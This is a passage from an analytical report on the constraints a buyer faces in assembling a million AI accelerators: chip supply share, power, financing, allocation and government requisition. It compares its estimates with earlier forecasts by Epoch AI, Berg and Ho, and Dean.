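For a cluster of a million accelerators, the buyer's share of shipments determines whether chip supply or the pace of installation is the limit. Colossus 2's pace of 39,000 a month equals 3% of all accelerators, or 6% of Nvidia's, at 2026 volumes. A buyer with a smaller share would have to wait for chips, while one with a larger share would need several projects at once to use them.

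Putting a million B300s in one place is even harder. They would provide about 2.5 million H100e, and Colossus 2, the largest site, has around 1.5 million. If the single-site record keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach 2.5 million in the spring of 2027. But of the sites Epoch AI tracks, QTS Cedar Rapids is due to exceed that level first, in November 2027. Epoch AI's timeline for that site begins in January 2025, almost three years earlier.

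A buyer could instead divide the work between sites. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in 2024, calculated the delay if data centres across the United States trained one model together over an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre. Each update of the model would need two trips around the loop, which take 110 milliseconds in total, so distance alone would not prevent very large training runs. Sending the data would take longer. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, one large network switch would need about five seconds per trip, but companies can install more switches and cables. Many uses other than training, such as answering customers' questions, don't need a single site.

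The same study shows that money can't solve the power problem quickly. It put the cost of a gas power plant without carbon capture at about $900 per kilowatt, so 3 gigawatts would cost under $3 billion, a few per cent of the cost of a million accelerators. The plant could be ready in under two years, but new transmission lines typically took about ten years, connecting new power plants to the grid took about five, and transformers took up to two. A buyer in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to generate power on site.

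A new buyer seeking 5 million accelerators is likely to run out of money first. Even the low cost estimate is more than five times what SpaceX raised in its share listing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises a study of Anthropic which found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading AI companies, but Anthropic has fast-growing revenue to show lenders. The same page reports that the five hyperscalers' combined capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so even the richest buyers have limited room for an extra $400 billion.

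A buyer with enough money would still be limited by chip supply and power. Five million accelerators are almost a third of the industry's 2026 output, and they would need power equal to roughly 70% of the combined capacity of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database.

### How published forecasts compare

Three earlier studies made similar calculations, mostly to find out how large AI training runs could become.

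In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year until 2030, limited mainly by packaging and memory. It assumed that one AI laboratory could obtain at most about 20% of production. Its median projection was that a laboratory could use 100 million H100e for a single training run in 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

Later data fit the study's production range well. DIGITIMES' counts of high-end accelerators grew by about 43% a year between 2024 and 2026, and the number of dies grew faster because each Blackwell package contains two. But the study's near-term figures were too low. It cited expectations of 1.5 million to 2 million H100 shipments in 2024, while Epoch AI later estimated that year's Hopper sales at about 2.7 million.

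No laboratory is known to have reached a 20% share of the world's working AI computing power by the end of 2025. OpenAI was using 10% to 15%. Google owned about a quarter of the chips sold, but Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's chips.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, asked what the US government could assemble if it combined private companies' computing resources and spent the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at their peaks, which would be $122 billion to $244 billion a year. They estimated from the trend in Nvidia's revenue that the project could have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027, nearly all the computing power in the United States. They also estimated that combining these resources would give the largest project four to five times the computing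 power it would otherwise have.

The market has since grown faster than that. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $272 billion in nine months of 2026, more than the upper end of the project's annual budget. If the world has about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026 and slightly over half of that capacity is in the United States, American companies will reach the project's 27 million H100e one year ahead of its schedule, without any government programme.

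Berg and Ho's power estimate looks much too low. They calculated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, or 270 watts each, partly by assuming that chips use 40% of their rated power. But a site has to be able to supply its peak demand. At full rated power, their calculation gives about 18 gigawatts. A Blackwell needs 0.9 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, which would bring the total to 24 gigawatts. Their conclusion that power would hold the project back less than chips is therefore weaker than it appears.

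*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provides the hardware estimates for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. It projects that total computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year, with chip production growing 1.65-fold and efficiency 1.35-fold. Under this forecast, the world would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, and the two or three largest users would each have 15% to 20% of that total.

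| | Dean's forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World total, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million |
| World total, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 52 million, if growth is 2.6-fold |
| Leading AI company's share, late 2025 | 9% | 8.5% (OpenAI) |
| xAI, end of 2025 | about 1.5 million H100e | 550,000 to 700,000 |
| Full cost per H100e, 2026 | $20,000 | $32,000 to $60,000 |

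OpenAI's 8.5% share is its 1.7 million H100e divided by all chips sold, the same method Dean uses. The 10% to 15% estimate is higher because it leaves out chips that were not yet running.

Dean's totals were good and, if anything, too low, but his forecast for xAI was too high. He expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025. It reached the total he had forecast in mid-2026, about six months late. This one case can't show that newcomers are always slower than forecast, but xAI missed the date despite unusually good access to chips.

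He also expected a leading AI company to start building its own data centres in late 2026 and acquire 6% of the world's computing power for about $90 billion. That share would be 6 million H100e at $15,000 each. At the costs in the table, $90 billion would buy only 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100e.

### Whether a buyer can pay for a larger share

If sellers auctioned their chips, a rich newcomer could choose its own share of supply, and it might be willing to pay a lot for a large one. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or around $15,000 for each of the roughly one million H100e it used on average that year. At that rate, a million Blackwells would rent for about $38 billion a year. If a buyer raised its share of all supply from 3% to 10%, its average accelerator would arrive about half a year earlier, which is worth around $19 billion before running costs. That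 would justify paying roughly 40% more for each chip.

Nvidia doesn't seem to sell this way. According to Tom's Hardware, it is honouring existing orders at the agreed prices, even though it expects this to lower its gross margin from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending January 2027. The general price rise planned for the following year wouldn't get any buyer chips ahead of others. Hyperscalers get the largest shares and pay less per chip than the average customer, which suggests that Nvidia gives more weight to an order's size and reliability than to its price. No public case shows a buyer getting a larger allocation from Nvidia just by offering more money.

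Higher offers work better where the owner of the chips is free to choose its customers. Rental prices per GPU-hour rose about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, that sum would have rented about a million H100e. Colossus 1 has around 300,000, so Anthropic was paying a premium unless its part of Colossus 2 was very large. Chinese buyers on the unofficial market also got restricted chips, mostly in small lots, by paying several times the normal price.

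A buyer can also raise its share by paying to expand supply, for example with a large prepayment that Nvidia uses to secure more components. Because factories take time to upgrade or build, this would help a buyer that wants chips in 2029 much more than one that wants them in 2027.

### Whether a government could take chips or capacity

A government could put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders, or take control of accelerators that companies have already installed.

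A buyer with priority would wait much less. If a government received half of Nvidia's output, it would have a million accelerators in about three months. The Manhattan Project used a priority rating called AAA to put its orders ahead of others. Berg and Ho note that the US invoked a more recent law, the Defense Production Act, over 100 times during the COVID pandemic. They suggest using it to speed up orders for power equipment and to requisition electricity from nearby plants. US export rules already influence who gets chips.

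Giving the government priority would not increase supply much in the short run. TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, outside American jurisdiction. Berg and Ho point out that a government might launch such a project during a war over Taiwan, when Nvidia could find it hard to supply the hardware at all. The government would also still need somewhere to put the chips.

Taking over existing data centres would be faster, because their accelerators already have power and cooling. Colossus 1, Colossus 2 and the Abilene site had about 1.1 million accelerators in total by the autumn of 2026. For a government that controlled them, T could be only weeks, mostly spent moving software and replacing the companies' work with its own.

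The legal basis for combining private computing power is much less clear. Berg and Ho assume the government does this, but they don't explain how it would acquire the chips. Seizing a company's property is a much bigger step than putting one order ahead of another. The owners would probably go to court, and the government might have to compensate both them and their customers. A negotiated contract like the one between Anthropic and SpaceX could provide much of the same capacity with less conflict.

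Other governments have fewer options than the US. They can take over data centres within their borders, but they can't order Nvidia to serve them first, and the US could respond by refusing export licences. A new private buyer can't requisition chips, and would wait longer if a government moved to the front of the queue.

### Whether old or mixed chips can serve

A buyer could also look for used accelerators. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, although experts disagree about how many, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. The main problem is that their owners are still using them or renting them out at high prices.

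The stock of old chips is also small compared with current output. Dean estimates that the world had 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024. At the 2026 rate, the industry ships that much new computing power in a little over three months. Hoppers are also a poor choice for a buyer short of electricity, since they need around 50% more electricity than Blackwells for the same computing power.

Mixing different types of chip complicates training. Developers usually divide each batch of training data among all the chips and update the model only when every chip has finished. If the shares are equal, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 GB200s, with a combined rating of 350,000 H100e. If every chip works at the pace of an H100, the cluster provides only 200,000 H100e, wasting 43% of its computing power.

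Engineers can reduce the loss from mixing chip types by giving faster chips more work or by using each type for a different job. xAI found its mixture of chips at Colossus 1 inefficient for training, but Anthropic still wanted to rent the site. Mixed chips are therefore much more useful for serving customers or running many separate experiments than for one large training run. Combining GPUs with TPUs or Trainium chips takes more work because engineers have to adapt software to each design.

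### The best case for a fast newcomer

The best-placed new buyer would be a company that already has money, an empty industrial building and its own power supply, and that Nvidia wants as a customer. If it started at the end of 2026, got its first accelerators running in eight months, as xAI did at Colossus 2, and then received 10% of Nvidia's output, it would have a million accelerators after about 20 months. If it could rent 300,000 of them from another company in the meantime, it would need about 17 months.

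Each of these conditions has a precedent. The company that Nvidia reclassified, probably SpaceX, accounted for 9% of Nvidia's data-centre sales over a full year. Anthropic has shown how much a buyer can expand by renting. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But nobody is known to have met all the conditions at once when starting from nothing. The newcomer would also have to install almost 80,000 accelerators a month, twice the average pace of Colossus 2. xAI needed 29 months to reach 780,000, although it began when the industry's output was about half as large.

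### The best case against

A company with money but no site, no supplier relationship and no credit rating would be far slower. If it started with bare land and got 1% of Nvidia's output, L would be about 18 months, and it would have 100,000 accelerators after roughly two and a half years and a million after seven. The formula does not account for retirements. After seven years some of the first chips would probably be worn out or too inefficient to run, so the company might never have a million working at once.

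A new buyer's share could also shrink as other buyers grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the two companies may well run out of money or customers first. But both are bidding for the neocloud capacity a newcomer would want to rent, and many of their contracts run into the 2030s.
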